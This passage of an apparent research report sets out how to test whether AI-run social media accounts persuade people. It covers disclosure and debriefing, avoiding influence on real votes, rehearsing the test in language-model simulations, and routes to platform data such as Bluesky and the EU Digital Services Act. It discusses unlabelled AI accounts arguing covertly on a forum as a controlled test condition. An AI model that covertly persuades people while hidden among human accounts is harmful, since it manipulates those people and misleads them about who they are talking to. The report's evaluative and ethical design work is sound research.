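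The test should label the AI if the platform would require a label. To study an unlabelled AI without deceiving people about the experiment, the evaluator can tell participants that some accounts may belong to an AI and that they will learn which ones at the end. This warning may make participants more suspicious than usual, so the result could understate the effect of a covert campaign. However, the warning doesn't have to reveal which accounts are AI, since participants in the Mastodon experiment knew that bots were present and still couldn't pick them out.

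The test could also influence a real vote. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing an issue that isn't on the ballot. Alternatively, the AI could argue for the measure in half of the treated communities and against it in the other half, and the evaluator could measure movement toward the AI's side. Average support would stay about the same if the two versions were equally persuasive, but they may not be on a forum where most automated accounts already favour one side.

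At the end, the evaluator should tell participants which accounts were automated, correct any false claims and let people withdraw their data. But participants who learn this after four weeks may change their minds again, which would spoil the survey at three months. Waiting until after that survey leaves them uninformed for longer, though the delay is easier to justify if the AI is restricted to accurate claims.

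### Rehearsing the test in a simulation

Before the real test, the evaluator can rehearse it in a simulation where, as on the simulated dating forum, they can calculate the true effect and check whether the planned analysis recovers it.

Shirani and Bayati built their simulation of the Facebook voting experiment partly for this purpose. Their simulated voters like posts, write replies, follow one another and decide when to log in next, so the network changes during the experiment as it would on a real platform. Five runs took more than 3 million calls to language models and about 19,200 hours of processor time, so repeating the simulation a thousand times to calculate a test's power would be very expensive. The evaluator can instead calculate power with a simple numerical model that uses assumed effects, and use language models only for a few full rehearsals, which might reveal faulty logging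 or an AI that breaks the forum's rules.

Since simulated effects can differ in size from real ones, a rehearsal is most useful for finding out when the analysis fails. The evaluator could add a coordinated network that copies the AI's arguments, let people move between communities, or make a tenth of the panel drop out after seeing the AI. If the estimate is badly wrong in any of these cases, the evaluator can change the design before involving real people.

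### Who has the necessary access

Only a platform can run the whole protocol on its own service. It can show or hide an account's posts for entire communities and record what everyone sees, on phones as well as computers. Platforms routinely run experiments but usually don't publish them, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms typically don't tell users about them.

A platform could apply the treatment while an outside team surveys the panel and publishes the result whatever it is. Meta and academics ran similar experiments during the 2020 American election. They changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts, then measured users' political attitudes. But such partnerships are rare, and the platform decides whom to work with and which changes to allow.

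Open networks give outsiders more control. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed that selects and orders posts, a labelling service that marks accounts or posts, or a complete app. Users can adopt these without losing their accounts or contacts. Researchers can also download a live stream of public activity, so they could map who replies to whom and group accounts into communities themselves. A modified app can record what its own users looked at and how long they spent reading, which the stream doesn't include.

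An evaluator could therefore test hiding automated posts on Bluesky without asking the company to run anything, but would still have to follow the company's rules and keep the software working throughout the test. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate experiments on open platforms high for realism, but low for ease of use and for keeping treated and untreated people apart. These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour the approach, so the low scores deserve particular attention.

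For persuasion, the main difficulty is that people have to choose the modified feed or app. If 2 percent of a person's contacts adopt it, the test captures at most 2 percent of any spillover from contacts. A browser extension on X has much the same limit. Recruiting entire communities could help, but Bluesky has fewer users than the largest platforms, and a community willing to switch apps together is probably unusual.

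Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a different kind of access, to non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can apply to a national regulator for this data if they study systemic risks to the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so an AI developer could not use this route to test its own model.

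The article gives researchers access to data, but no right to run an experiment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for access to "data held by providers". A platform can ask for a request to be changed if the data don't exist, as with the results of an experiment it has never run. A platform can run an experiment voluntarily, but researchers can't use these rules to make it do so.

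Data access could still fill gaps in an outsider's experiment. The Commission gives individual histories of what users saw and how they responded as an example of data that researchers can request. If panel members agreed to link their accounts, these histories could replace the browser log and would also cover what they saw on phones. The evaluator would still need to estimate which accounts were automated.

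The process has been slow so far. Applications opened in late October 2025, and regulators have 80 working days, or longer in justified cases, to decide whether to pass a request to the platform. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data that researchers filed on the first day. The Irish regulator rejected it the following February for failing five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and data security. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, and none had obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). That month, the Commission and national regulators met platforms to prepare for the first approved requests (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had still approved none in September, according to *Making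 Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

Funding is another obstacle. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling point out that applicants have to document their funding before they can request data, while funders often want to know that the data will be available before they pay. They still urge researchers to apply, because regulators need strong cases to enforce the law against reluctant platforms. Once a regulator has approved a request, the platform can propose changes but can't simply refuse.

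The most valuable data may come from experiments that platforms have already run. The Commission's examples include the results of A/B tests, in which a platform randomly gives users different versions of a feature. If a platform has tested a stricter bot filter on a random sample of users, it has run a version of the hiding experiment, perhaps with millions of people. Its records would probably show clicks and time spent on the site but not beliefs. Researchers could add a survey only if the test was still running and the platform agreed to help them contact users in both groups.
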